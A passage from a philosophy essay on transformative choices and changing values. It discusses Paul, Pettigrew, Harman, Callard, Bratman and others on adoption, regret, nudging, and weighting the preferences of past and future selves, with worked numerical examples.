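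Even if they could find a number, another problem would remain. If Pettigrew decides by his present values, he ignores the outlook of the parent who would have to live with the decision. If he decides by the parent's values, he follows standards that he doesn't accept and would come to accept only because he had followed them, which looks like abandoning his present self. Paul doubts that imagination can give Pettigrew the parent's outlook. He can picture his present self with a child, tired and missing his friends, but this isn't the same as seeing that life as someone who already has a parent's priorities.

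### Choosing to find out

Paul's own answer is that a person can ask whether they want to discover what life as a parent is like and who they would become, rather than try to work out how good that life would be. She calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. The present self can answer this question because a wish to find out is a preference it already has. The answer also doesn't depend on things going well. Paul writes that even choices that bring hardship "are not without revelation" (quoted in Rushton, *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*).

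Revelation can seem a poor reason for having a child, who will need parents with more than curiosity about parenthood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* suggests Paul could reply that this is a moral objection, which applies equally to people who have children out of self-interest. Revelation also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, such as adopting a child and entering a monastery, since they would discover something either way. The philosopher Agnes Callard objects that Paul has no way to value one discovery above another. Without one, a person could choose heroin for the sake of revelation too. They could rule it out because they know what it does to people, but they would then be relying on other people's experience, and Paul needs to explain why they can't do the same with parenthood.

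### Asking people who have done it

Many of Paul's critics think we can learn more from other people than she allows. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has some evidence about what parenthood is like. Paul replies that if Harman had learned enough in this way, the transformative experience had come earlier. This reply preserves Paul's definition, but it means that whether having a first child is transformative depends on what the parent already knows. An adviser would have to find that out for each client.

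Other critics accept that we can't know what such an experience is like, but say we don't need to. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a positive experience, though nobody can describe it. It would be rational to look. Rachel McKinnon argues similarly that a person who doesn't know what life after gender transition will be like can still have good reason to transition if their present life is bad enough.

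Pettigrew treats an unknown utility as one more thing to be uncertain about, like the weather. A person can average the values *u* that they might come to place on being a parent, weighting each by their credence in it:

$$V(\text{adopt}) = \sum_{u} P(\text{I would value being a parent at } u \,\|\, \text{adopt})\; u$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child-free life is worth 6 to him. After talking to parents, he thinks there is a 70% chance that he would value being a parent at 12 and a 30% chance that he would value it at −2. Adopting then has an expected value of 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × (−2) = 7.8, which is more than 6, so he should adopt, even though he can't yet know what being a parent is like.

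Sarah Moss points out that Pettigrew can't simply take his percentages from parents in general. Suppose half of all people who give birth describe the experience as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. Then a woman who may decline an epidural doesn't know that her own chance is a half. Similarly, if only 30% of parents who hesitated for ten years came to value parenthood at 12, and the rest valued it at −2, the expected value of adopting would fall to 2.2, and Pettigrew should stay child-free. It may be very hard to know which parents he resembles, but patients have the same trouble with survival rates for an operation, and they don't usually conclude that the rates are useless.

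Paul replies that a choice like this should be authentic. Someone who adopts a child because of other people's reports isn't choosing based on what the life would be like for them, and hasn't decided for themselves how much value to give each outcome. Many people seem to share this ideal. In a study described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Oktar and Lombrozo asked people to choose between two possible partners. One was a better match according to a method they were told to assume was accurate, and the other was someone they had an instinctive rapport with. Participants strongly preferred the second, and they favoured intuition more in choices where they thought authenticity was at stake.

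Still, consulting the figures doesn't obviously make a choice less one's own. Pettigrew might ask other parents about their old age because he badly wants a happy one himself. Paul's worry has more force when applied to whose utilities go into the sum. The 12 is the value he would place on parenthood after he had changed, and today he might put it at 3. He can use the calculation to estimate how likely he is to approve of the life he ends up with, but he still needs a reason to be guided by that approval when he doesn't share the values behind it.

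### Big decisions and small steps

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had raised a similar problem before Paul. *Big Decisions* (2006) compares decision theory with Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but breaks down for the very small and the very large. She thought that decision theory likewise works for ordinary decisions. A big decision is one that changes a person at the core and can't be taken back. In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, she called making such a decision opting and contrasted it with converting and drifting.

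"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, discusses very small choices. A shopper faced with identical cans of soup has no reason to prefer one, so he just picks. They suggested that people may do something similar with their most basic values, since citing those values as the reason for holding them would be circular. If that is right, neither the earlier nor the later self can fully justify its outlook, and a later self that demands such a justification from the earlier one could not provide one for itself.

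Ullmann-Margalit advised people to be reasonable when they can't be rational, by making a smaller break with their old life and keeping the option to return to it. A couple can live together before they marry. Ruth could have rented a cottage for six months before buying one.

Such a trial is sensible, but while Ruth learned about the cottage, six months of evenings alone might also begin to change what she wanted from an evening. She would then be deciding whether to stay by slightly different values from those she started with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes falling in love as a gradual change of this kind. Smiling at a new acquaintance, or having coffee or dinner with them, doesn't transform anyone, but someone looking back after decades together may find that they could never have imagined the life they now have. Each step can be reasonable by the person's standards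 at the time, even if they would have rejected the outcome at the beginning. So small steps make it easier to turn back, but they don't provide a judge whose values have stayed the same.

### Reaching for values one only partly grasps

Callard offers a better reason to trust a later self whose values are different. In *Aspiration* (2018), she discusses people trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. Someone who takes up wine tasting may not know at first what to notice in the glass, but they keep going because they suspect there is something worth appreciating. Callard calls such reasons proleptic, meaning that they are provisional and aimed at a good of which the person has only an "inchoate, anticipatory, and indirect grasp".

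An aspirant already regards their own judgment as unfinished. Suppose that after two years of classes, the wine student finds the sweet white they used to love dull. Their later self isn't overruling the earlier one, who enrolled to become a better judge. If the student's friends now trust the trained palate, they are doing what the untrained student would have wanted. There is a case for deference here because the earlier self was trying to become the kind of judge the later self is, whether or not later values are generally more accurate.

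This covers much of life, including much of education, learning a craft, and gradually coming to a religious faith. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness in everything and can't see the point of frivolity, but would like to value frivolity a little more. He plans to spend more time with his friend Gail, who he thinks has the balance right. If he ends up joking more and finding his old self rather stiff, the earlier Giang has little reason to object.

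Callard would include many parents too. People often spend years thinking about having children and learning what they can, so the moment of decision is, in her words, "embedded in a longer transformative journey". That describes a couple who have longed for a family, but not someone who has an unplanned child or has one only to please a partner, even if they end up just as devoted.

Pettigrew's Aneri falls outside the account too. She can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. She values conformity only slightly more than making her own decisions, and police work would frustrate her. But she knows that people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and that after some time in the police she would probably value conformity more and find that the work suited her. Her values would change because she got used to the job, not because she was trying to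 become more conformist. Emigration, illness and war can also change people's values without their having sought the new ones, and so can religious conversion, as with Saul of Tarsus, who did not set out for Damascus hoping to become a Christian.

Even someone who does aspire to new values may fail to acquire them. The wine student might end up caring mostly about labels and prices, and sincerely believe that this is what it means to appreciate wine. Since the student began with only a vague idea of the goal, they may not notice that they haven't reached it. A teacher might notice, or an old friend who remembers that the student wanted to taste things properly. So Callard gives us good reason to defer to a later self who has found what the earlier one was looking for, but the later self's word isn't always enough to establish that it has.

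### Better off, by whose judgment?

Aneri chooses her own job, but the problem is harder when somebody else sets out to change what a person does. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended policies that steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options. For instance, an employer might enrol staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. The aim was to make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) takes this to mean that a nudge is legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, plenty of time to reflect and no irrational thinking.

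Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds that people's own judgment of whether a nudge made them better off works as a test when the nudge helps them get what they already want or helps them with self-control. The test doesn't work well when the nudge itself produces the preference that leads a person to approve of it later. For those cases, he suggests asking directly about people's welfare, or looking at what well-informed people select when they have to choose actively.

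One of his examples is Thomas, who is considering an operation and will be happy with his decision whichever way his doctor nudges him. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes the economist Robert Sugden's reply that it is a mistake to think the nudge changes Thomas's preferences, since a doctor who recommends the operation may be directing Thomas's attention to its benefits. Sugden also doubts that people have latent preferences for officials to discover. If he is right, Thomas's later contentment can't reveal what he wanted all along.

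If the government nudged Pettigrew into adopting and he bonded with the child and was glad, the nudge would pass the test, even though officials steered him away from the life he preferred, knowing that his preferences would change. Pettigrew argues that also requiring his approval beforehand wouldn't be enough to fix the test. In his second case, someone values life as a parent at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but becoming a parent would lower those values to 12 and 8. They would prefer parenthood both before and after, yet they would surely be better off staying child-free with a slight regret. Pettigrew proposes applying the test to a weighted average of the person's values at different times. With some weights, this would let officials nudge a reluctant person into parenthood if that person would come to love it enough, which is close to the result he wanted to avoid.

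He adds a safeguard for people who haven't settled how much weight to give their future selves. Officials may nudge them only with strong evidence that they would decide in favour of the nudge. Otherwise the government would be shaping its citizens' ends, which he compares to party political propaganda in schools. The citizens' endorsement of their new ends wouldn't justify the nudge, since successful propaganda also leads people to endorse the ends it promotes.

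Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude in *As Judged by Themselves* that the standard gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people may be happy whichever option they choose. They suggest that welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

Those doubts are easy to see with cochlear implants, which deaf children ideally receive before the age of three. A child that young has no settled values for the parents to consult. The child may grow up glad to have had the implant in a hearing community, or equally glad to have gone without it in a deaf one, but won't know what the other life would have been like. Parents who try to choose the life with more welfare need a view of how much hearing matters to a good life, and disability advocates dispute the common view that deafness makes a life worse. The parents may be entitled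 to decide, but the child's judgment doesn't settle the question.

Sunstein acknowledged something like this in 2019, when he wrote that there is "no alternative to resorting to some kind of external standard" (quoted in Mitrouchev and Buonomo, 2023, *Identity, ethics and behavioural welfare economics*). Mitrouchev and Buonomo consider several rules for choosing between a person's selves, such as always siding with the present one, the first one or the majority, and find them all arbitrary. They propose first working out what makes someone the same person over time. That might show whether the later self is responsible for what the earlier one did, but it wouldn't tell Ruth's adviser which of her opinions about the cottage to follow.

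Fabian and Dold (2022), in *Agentic preferences*, object that relying on later approval permits manipulation. They read an earlier paper by Paul and Sunstein as accepting such approval as sufficient. The 2025 essay doesn't go that far, but the objection applies to anyone who does. Their example is a cafeteria that switches to smaller plates, after which customers take less food and are just as satisfied. People take plate size as a sign of how much it is normal to eat, so the customers' satisfaction doesn't show whether the large plates had been misleading them or the small plates introduced a new bias.

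Fabian and Dold would rather have officials serve what they call agentic preferences. These are fairly stable preferences that people form by trying to live up to an ideal and noticing how it feels. A would-be astronaut who keeps skipping the gym but loves her astrochemistry course may discover that she would prefer a research job on the ground. Fabian and Dold compare the ideal she starts with to the self that Callard's aspirants are trying to become. An advantage of their approach is that officials would need evidence of what someone was already working towards, so they would have no grounds for nudging Pettigrew into adopting if he had never wanted to be a parent.

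### What experience teaches

The same experience can also change people's values in opposite directions. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war may make one person kinder and another more callous. After the same campaign, one veteran might think that looking after strangers matters more than almost anything, while another thinks that strangers deserve nothing from her. Both know what it is like to be under fire, which a civilian couldn't learn from reading memoirs, so each has evidential authority over her earlier self on that subject. But their knowledge of war can't by itself show that either veteran's values have improved, because they share that knowledge and still disagree.

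If Pettigrew adopted, he too would learn things that his earlier self could not have known, such as what it is like to comfort his own child after a first heartbreak. He might find that he had exaggerated some of his fears about parenthood. He might also be sure he had been wrong to care so much about time with his friends, but he would need some reason for thinking so besides being a father now.

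## Does being glad afterwards show that the choice was right?

Someone who adopts a child after years of doubt may conclude that he was right to do it because he is glad he did. People also reason this way about choices they haven't made yet. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she couldn't decide whether to work on a paper or see a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad of it the next day, and concluded that she should work.

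Harman uses "glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, so a person can be glad in this sense while in a bad mood. This kind of gladness is sometimes worthless as a guide to whether the choice was right. A drug might make a person delighted with a series of disastrous decisions, including the decision to take the drug. An explorer might be glad to have made an expensive expedition because misleading evidence suggested it had led to an important discovery. Harman sets such cases aside because something is wrong with the later attitude. She is more interested in cases where the attitude is reasonable and well informed but the choice was still bad.

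### The fourteen-year-old mother

Harman's clearest example comes from Derek Parfit. A fourteen-year-old girl wants to have a baby, and people try to persuade her to wait until she can give a child a better start in life. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, argues that each person's existence in fact depends on when their parents conceived them, so if she waits, she will have a different child and the baby she could have now will never exist. Parfit was asking how our choices affect future generations, while Harman asks what the girl can conclude from knowing that she would love this baby and would never wish she had waited.

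Harman takes it as uncontroversial that the girl should wait. The argument for conceiving now works equally well in reverse, which is one sign that it has gone wrong. If she waits and has a child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited. The same reasoning would then imply both that she should conceive now and that she should not.

We could avoid the contradiction by concluding only that both options are reasonable, since she will be glad either way. Harman rejects this too, because the girl's life would go much better if she waited, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see that. People also shouldn't choose whatever would make them *most* glad. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children, a career she enjoys and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. But if she had one, she would find it unbearable to think of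 that child not existing. If she didn't, she would be glad she had been prudent, but much less passionately.

Harman thinks the reasoning relies on a principle like Arntzenius's Desire Reflection, restricted to later preferences that are reasonable and that I will hold when I am no less informed and no worse at judging value. Deferring to later beliefs can make sense because beliefs aim at the truth whenever a person holds them. But a reasonable preference needn't aim at the best outcome. The young mother can admit that it would have been better to wait and still prefer that her child exists, because she loves him. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason to prefer conceiving.

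The same explanation covers some choices that don't affect who exists. Harman thinks that parents whose deaf child has grown up needn't wish they had chosen a cochlear implant, because they love the person their child has become. She also thinks that parents of a deaf baby should choose the implant. Many deaf adults disagree, and her advice depends on her view that the disadvantages of deafness for a child outweigh the benefits of deaf culture. Her objection to inferring that a choice was right from being glad about it doesn't depend on that view, because the parents' love for their grown-up child couldn't show that deafness is no disadvantage, even if that were true.

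### What love commits people to

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace examines the mother's attitude in his book *The View from Here*. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) distinguishes pangs of regret from what he calls all-in regret, a settled preference that things had been otherwise. He compares all-in regret to an intention, because a person who has it would change the past if they could. Affirmation is the opposite attitude, and nobody can hold both towards the same thing. The mother may feel pain about her decision and believe it was wrong, but be unable to feel all-in regret about it, because without it her child would never have existed. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The View from Here* explains that her new situation gives her new reasons to love and care for the child, but doesn't provide a justification that was missing when she conceived.

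Wallace uses this to answer Bernard Williams's argument about the painter Gauguin. In Williams's version of his life, Gauguin wrongs his family by leaving them to paint in the South Seas. If he succeeds as an artist, he won't be able to regret leaving, and Williams infers that success would justify the decision after the event. In *Replies*, Wallace accepts that the successful Gauguin can't wish he had stayed, because leaving made possible the life he now cares about. But Wallace denies that this justifies what Gauguin did, any more than the mother's love for her child justifies having conceived at fourteen.

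Wallace thinks that loving something commits us to affirming everything it required. Suppose a man's grandparents met in a refugee camp after fleeing a war. His children wouldn't exist without the war, so by this reasoning his love for them commits him to affirming it. Wallace accepts such conclusions, though he reports that Thomas Nagel found some of them "outrageous". One could reply that a parent can love a child without taking any view on whether the events that led to the child should have happened. But then the young mother's love wouldn't commit her to affirming her decision either. Nobody would offer the man's happy family as evidence that the war was justified, whichever account of his attitude is correct.

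### The frothy book and the bleak book

Pettigrew objects to the inference because he thinks anyone who reasons from gladness alone ignores what they value when they choose. His objection doesn't rely on any claim about which outcome is objectively better.

Suppose a man can reread either a thriller or a romantic novel. Whichever he picks will absorb him so much that he ends up rating it 9 and the other book 2. (The ratings here and below are illustrative.) Right now he would much rather read the romance. Since he will rate either book 9 if he chooses it, his later ratings give him no reason to favour one over the other, and his present preference should decide. The thriller would therefore be the wrong choice, even though he would be glad he had chosen it.

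Pettigrew's Deborah is in the same position with much more at stake. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. She would love either child and be glad she had that child, but she now strongly prefers to have a child without the disease, so she should wait.

Harman would agree with Pettigrew about Deborah, but they could disagree about the fourteen-year-old. If the girl already wants a baby more than anything else, her present preference favours having one, so Pettigrew could object only if her later life would be sufficiently worse by her own later standards. Harman can say that the girl is wrong to want a baby now, however much she wants one and however she will feel later.

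Pettigrew also argues that being glad about a choice rests on the wrong comparison. This time he could read a light, uplifting book or a harrowing, bleak one, and has no preference beforehand. Whichever he read, he would again come to prefer it to the other, but the bleak one would lower his spirits so much that he would take little satisfaction in anything.

| | Rating of the frothy book | Rating of the bleak book |
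|---|---|---|
| After reading the frothy book | 9 | 4 |
| After reading the bleak book | 1 | 3 |

He would be glad of the frothy book, because 9 is more than 4, and glad of the bleak one, because 3 is more than 1. But if he reads the frothy book he ends up with an outcome he rates 9, and if he reads the bleak one he ends up with an outcome he rates 3. He should obviously read the frothy one. In symbols, let *U*ₐ be the utilities he will have if he chooses *a*, and *U*ᵦ those he will have if he chooses *b*. He will be glad of *a* if

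$$U_a(a) > U_a(b)$$

but what matters to the choice, when he has no preference beforehand, is whether

$$U_a(a) > U_b(b)$$

This second comparison leaves out the rating of 4 for the bleak book, because that rating comes from a reader who never picked the book up. Bykvist's *Prudence for changing selves* (2006) defends a similar view, on which what it is prudent to do depends on how you feel about a life while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about a life you never led.

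Comparing the 9 with the 3 assumes that the two possible readers use the scale in the same way. That is easy to accept when one is cheerful and the other is depressed by a novel. It would be harder to say whether a contented monk's 9 is higher than a contented parent's 8.

### Regret whichever way one chooses

Both books are examples of what Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call self-reinforcing choices in *Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (2015). If you make a self-reinforcing choice, you will come to think it was the best one, whereas you will come to think a self-frustrating choice was the worst.

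Bykvist's example of a self-frustrating choice is someone deciding whether to marry. If they stay single, they will wish they had married. If they marry, they will wish they had stayed single, because marriage will give them what Bykvist calls perfectionist ideas about it. Pettigrew's example is Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the finished book would no longer meet them, and she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will regret not writing a book that would have met them.

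Cheragh will regret either choice, so someone who wanted above all to avoid regret could not advise her. Pettigrew nevertheless thinks the choice is no harder than any other. Suppose that if she writes the novel, she will rate her life at 6 and the life she would have had without it at 7. If she doesn't write it, she will rate her life at 4 and imagine that the novel would have made it an 8. She will rate her life higher if she writes the novel, so she should write it unless she now prefers not to.

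Her later opinion of the book may still be correct. She will be a better critic by then, so she has evidential authority if she says the dialogue is wooden. But the book's quality is a separate question from whether writing it was worth five years of her life, and a harsh critic can easily confuse the two.

Harman considers a stricter test, which recommends an action only if you would be glad you had done it and would also regret not having done it. She suspects that this test might fail too, but doesn't find a clear case where it does. One of Pettigrew's examples seems to be one. He can read a story about two friends or one about a larger group. The story about two friends will cheer him up but make him wish he had read the other. The story about the group will sadden him, because his own friends have scattered, but he will think that the other would have been worse. The story about the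 group passes Harman's test, yet Pettigrew thinks he should read the one about two friends, because he will be happier if he does.

That may sound paradoxical, so he offers a simpler case. You choose between two menus. With the first, you get lemon sorbet and a pill that will make you love the sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more. With the second, you get the chocolate ice cream and a pill that will make you hate both, the chocolate slightly less. You will prefer chocolate whichever menu you take, but you should obviously take the first.

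### When the values stay the same

Pettigrew concludes that "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning is always deeply mistaken without further premises, even about going for a run. Someone deciding whether to run would also need to know, for example, that they don't now prefer to stay in and watch a film. Harman defends her own decision to work on her paper. Working was better in every way she ought to care about, which would explain both why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. Her expected gladness was therefore good evidence that working was the right choice, though it didn't make it right.

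They disagree less than it seems. If a person's values will be the same before the choice and after either option, the two rows of Pettigrew's table are identical. Suppose the reader will rate the frothy book 9 and the bleak one 4 whichever he reads, as he does now. He can then compare 9 with 4 to work out both which choice he would be glad of and which to make. This comparison also takes account of his present values, since they are the same as his later ones. The premises Pettigrew requires usually hold for an evening's work or a run, and people don't bother to state them.

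Hindsight is most convincing in cases like Ruth's. Her regret over the lost morning train is good evidence that the flat would have suited her better. It is weaker evidence that she was wrong to buy, since she may have had good reason in the spring to expect the train to keep running. Similarly, a drunk driver who gets home safely may be glad that he didn't pay for a taxi, but that doesn't show he was right to drive.

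Harman lists several facts that can defeat the evidence from gladness. The gladness may be unreasonable or misinformed, or it may come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. The last two will often apply to an adoptive father's gladness. But not everything the father says about fatherhood depends on love. If he reports that he had feared he would never sleep again but slept well after the first year, he is correcting a forecast, and someone still deciding whether to adopt can learn from it.

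### Regret as a help in keeping to a plan

Anticipated regret has a more limited use for someone who already has a plan. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines a person who likes wine with dinner but also likes to work afterwards, so they have a policy of drinking only one glass. During dinner, they regularly come to prefer a second glass, just this once. They should drink it if it is always rational to act on one's current preferences, but if they must keep to the policy merely because they adopted it, they seem to be worshipping a rule.

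Bratman's answer relies on a no-regret condition, which Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, divides into two parts: if you stick to the plan, you will be glad at the end that you did, and if you abandon it, you will regret doing so. The person at dinner meets both. Bratman thinks a contrary preference normally overrides the presumption in favour of a plan, but can fail to do so when the person knows they would regret acting on it. This gives the person at dinner a reason to resist the second glass, but it doesn't show that the policy was wise in the first place.

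The condition also helps with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will give you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a day or two, but you needn't drink it to keep the money. Most people find they couldn't form the intention. Bratman thinks this is because you know you would regret drinking the toxin when the money was already in the bank.

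The drinker and the toxin-taker will care about the same things afterwards as they did when they made their plans. In *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, Hinchman (2017) considers a case where the person's concerns will change. Suppose you are about to join a cult that will make you hate your parents, and you decide to spend a last week with them to show them you love them. You know you will permanently regret that week, but this has no bearing on whether you should spend it with them. Hinchman concludes that what matters is whether you would regret having trusted your earlier intention if you still had the outlook you had when you formed it. That gives the right result about the cult, but only because it leaves out the later self who will actually exist.

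Holton's own example shows that the condition can also be too strict. Yuri loves both Tonia and Lara, and whenever he is with one of them, he vows to commit himself to her. All three can see that he should settle with one of them. But if he is contented by nature, he won't regret abandoning either commitment, and if he is discontented, he will regret keeping either. Either way, he fails one part of the condition, though he still has good reason to make up his mind and stick to his decision.

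Bratman's later paper, *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), gives a larger role to a person's wish to govern their own life over time. Someone who resolved in the morning to have only one drink at a party may want to act together with their earlier self, and this can be a reason to stop at one. Bratman allows that other aims may outweigh it.

### Asking people whether they regret it

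Suppose a researcher asks a thousand people who moved from the city to the country whether they regret it, and nine hundred say no. Of a thousand others who considered moving but stayed, nine hundred also say they don't regret their choice. Together, the results may show only that people get used to where they live, even though the first alone looks like a reason to move. If most people in both groups had said they regretted their choice, that wouldn't show that they had all chosen badly. A person can regret either option, as Cheragh would whether or not she wrote her novel.

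Asking both groups how satisfied they are with their lives would be more useful. That comes closer to comparing the 9 with the 3, if the groups were alike to begin with and use the scale in the same way. To answer a question about regret, each person has to compare the life they know with one they can only imagine, and judge both by values that the life they know has helped to form.

When Ruth says that she should have stayed in the flat, she is comparing two years of quiet evenings at the cottage with dinners she can only imagine, and she may be leaving out the noise from the bar. She is also judging as someone who has had enough solitude, partly because she had so much of it at the cottage. If she had stayed in the flat, she might have spent those two years wishing for a garden.

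## Can the judgments of different times be weighed together?

Ruth at thirty-five and Ruth at thirty-seven each judge the cottage by values the other doesn't fully share, so an adviser might try to give both of them a say. Families and committees often decide this way when their members want different things. Ruth's case is odder, because the older Ruth can't speak before the decision, and whether she ever exists depends on what is decided.

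### A life rated from no particular date

Bricker developed his theory of prudence for such cases. It averages the ratings a person gives a possible life at each moment of the life they actually lead. A preference therefore counts for more if it is strong or if the person holds it for many years.

Bricker's reason for averaging a person's ratings over time, rather than summing them, is the case of a man with incurable cancer who can die now or live through a final year of mental and physical decline. Suppose he would die at fifty or at fifty-one, and in every year of either life he would rate the longer life at 100 and the shorter at 101. The longer life has the higher sum (51 × 100 = 5,100, against 50 × 101 = 5,050), although he never wanted the extra year. The shorter life has the higher average, which matches what he wanted throughout.

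Some choices also change the preferences a person will later use to judge them. Bricker imagines a philosopher who can take a teaching job in rural Wyoming or drive a taxi in New York. He dislikes the countryside, and would go on disliking it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would come to prefer rodeos to symphonies, and would be much happier with his life than he would be as a taxi driver. Bricker thinks it would be prudent to move. He compares how the teacher would rate life in Wyoming with how the taxi driver would rate life in New York, and ignores what the taxi driver would think of Wyoming.

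Under Bykvist's rule, how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant, which supports the same comparison. Bykvist also warns of incoherence if preferences determine what is better for us while desires determine what is good for us. Take the person who will regret either marrying or staying single. Suppose that once married, they would rate marriage at 2 and single life at 3, but if they stayed single, they would rate single life at −2 and marriage at −1. Marriage would then be good for them and single life bad, yet as a married person they would prefer to be single. Under Bykvist's rule we compare only the 2 with the −2, so they should marry.

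These theories may make it too easy to improve a life by changing the person who judges it. Bricker considers a pill that would leave someone completely satisfied with whatever happened to them. He replies that such a sharp break in a person's preferences would be like death, so the satisfied person might not be the one who took the pill. But this reply works only because the pill acts suddenly. A drug that made someone slightly more complacent each year for forty years would cause no sharp break, and many people would still refuse it.

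### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew also averages over selves, but allows some to count for more than others. He proposes that people choose the act with the highest value on this formula:

$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \,\|\, a) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{si}\, U_{si}(a \,\&\, w_s)$$

Here *a* is an act and *s* is a state, which specifies the world around the person, *w*ₛ, and what the person values at each time from *t*₁ to *t*ₙ. *P*(*s* ‖ *a*) is the person's present credence that *s* will hold if they do *a*. *U*ₛᵢ is their utility function at time *t*ᵢ in that state, and αₛᵢ is its weight. The weights in each state lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The formula uses only present credences because these should already reflect whatever the person knows about their other selves' beliefs.

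Pettigrew thinks that averaging the selves' final verdicts, though simpler, can hide a disagreement. In his example, two friends, Maura and Noni, are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biography of the president or a drama set in the city. Maura would rate the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, Noni would do the reverse, and both rate staying at home at 0. Each is 75% confident that it is the film she would like, so each expects 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 from going. But whichever film it is, their average rating will be −1, so on average they would do better to stay at home.

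The example also shows a weakness in Pettigrew's method, one he credits Matthias Hild with identifying. If the friends describe the outcome only as "seeing *Washington*", they each rate it at 1, and averaging their utilities favours going to the cinema after all. Pettigrew's solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail that adding more would not change any self's utility. That removes the inconsistency, but someone deciding whether to adopt a child would have to list everything they might ever come to care about.

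### Aneri's two jobs

Aneri, who is choosing between the police and a conservation job, shows how the formula works. Suppose she rates conservation work at 7 now and would still rate it at 7 if she took it up. She rates police work at 3, but would rate it at 8 once her values had adjusted to the job. If her later self has weight α and her present self has the rest, then

$$V(\text{police}) = 3(1 - \alpha) + 8\alpha = 3 + 5\alpha$$

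Conservation work is worth 7 whatever the weights are, so Aneri should join the police only if α is greater than 0.8. If she gave both selves equal weight, police work would score 5.5, so she should choose conservation.

Bykvist's rule seems to favour police work, since Aneri would rate that life at 8 while leading it and the other life at 7 while leading that one. Bricker's average depends on how long each outlook lasts. If Aneri spends ten years of adult life with her present values and fifty with an officer's, police work averages (10 × 3 + 50 × 8) / 60, or about 7.2, which is just enough to favour it. If she held her present values for twenty of those sixty years, it would average only about 6.3.

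Aneri can't be certain that her values will adjust, so the choice also depends on how likely she thinks that is. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that they will, and that otherwise she will go on rating police work at 3, her later self needs a weight of about 0.89 for police work to be the better choice. If she puts the chance at 80% or less, no weight is high enough.

### Where the weights come from

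Pettigrew doesn't think rationality requires any particular set of weights. He suggests some things to consider, starting from Parfit's idea that we may care more about selves to whom we are more closely connected. Aneri will probably share more memories and beliefs with herself next year than with herself at sixty, so she may give next year's self more weight. She may also give more weight to selves who share her values, and so less to the police officer who prizes conformity.

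Pettigrew wants shared values to matter because equal weights would often favor adapting to bad conditions. Suppose a woman can campaign against an oppressive regime or teach herself to like it. She rates life under the regime at 2, and the slightly better society her campaign would bring about at 4. If she adapted, her future self would rate the regime at 9. If her past, present and future selves count equally, adapting scores (2 + 2 + 9) / 3, or about 4.3, and campaigning scores 4. Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable, and can avoid it by giving little weight to a future self who has come to value oppression.

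Shared values also explain why Fernando can sign up for the charity scheme even if his retired self will badly want the money back. The more extreme his later wishes become, the further they are from his present ones and the less weight they get. But the same reasoning lets a person with bad values discount the better ones they will hold later. Burri's Fernanda, who now wants to spend her pension on portraits, could discount her generous later self just as Fernando discounts his selfish one.

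### Do abandoned desires count?

So far the past has hardly mattered, because Aneri's past and present selves agree. Parfit wrote that when he was young he most wanted to be a poet, and that he wanted this whether or not he would go on wanting it. He later lost the desire, and asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems. R. M. Hare imagined unexpectedly getting an offer to work as an engine driver after he had become a classical scholar, and asked whether his boyhood wish to drive trains should carry any weight.

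Richard Brandt, whom Pettigrew quotes, thought it would be strange for people to decide partly by what they wanted ten years ago. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) attributes to Bykvist the similar view that a past preference about the present counts only if the person's present preferences sustain it. But Dale Dorsey argues that past projects can still give people reasons.

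An example from Bricker supports Dorsey's side. A man has devoted his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. As he finishes it, he falls fatally ill and calmly decides that he no longer cares about fame. He can send the manuscript to a publisher or leave it where nobody will find it. If someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave this decision to his changed later self, he would probably have said "definitely not", so Bricker thinks prudence must take the earlier wish into account.

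It is easier to agree with Bricker about the manuscript than to think that Parfit should have written poems. The dying man only has to post a parcel, and the book he cared about for decades already exists. Parfit would have had to spend years on work he no longer wanted to do, and the poems might not have been what he had hoped for when he was young.

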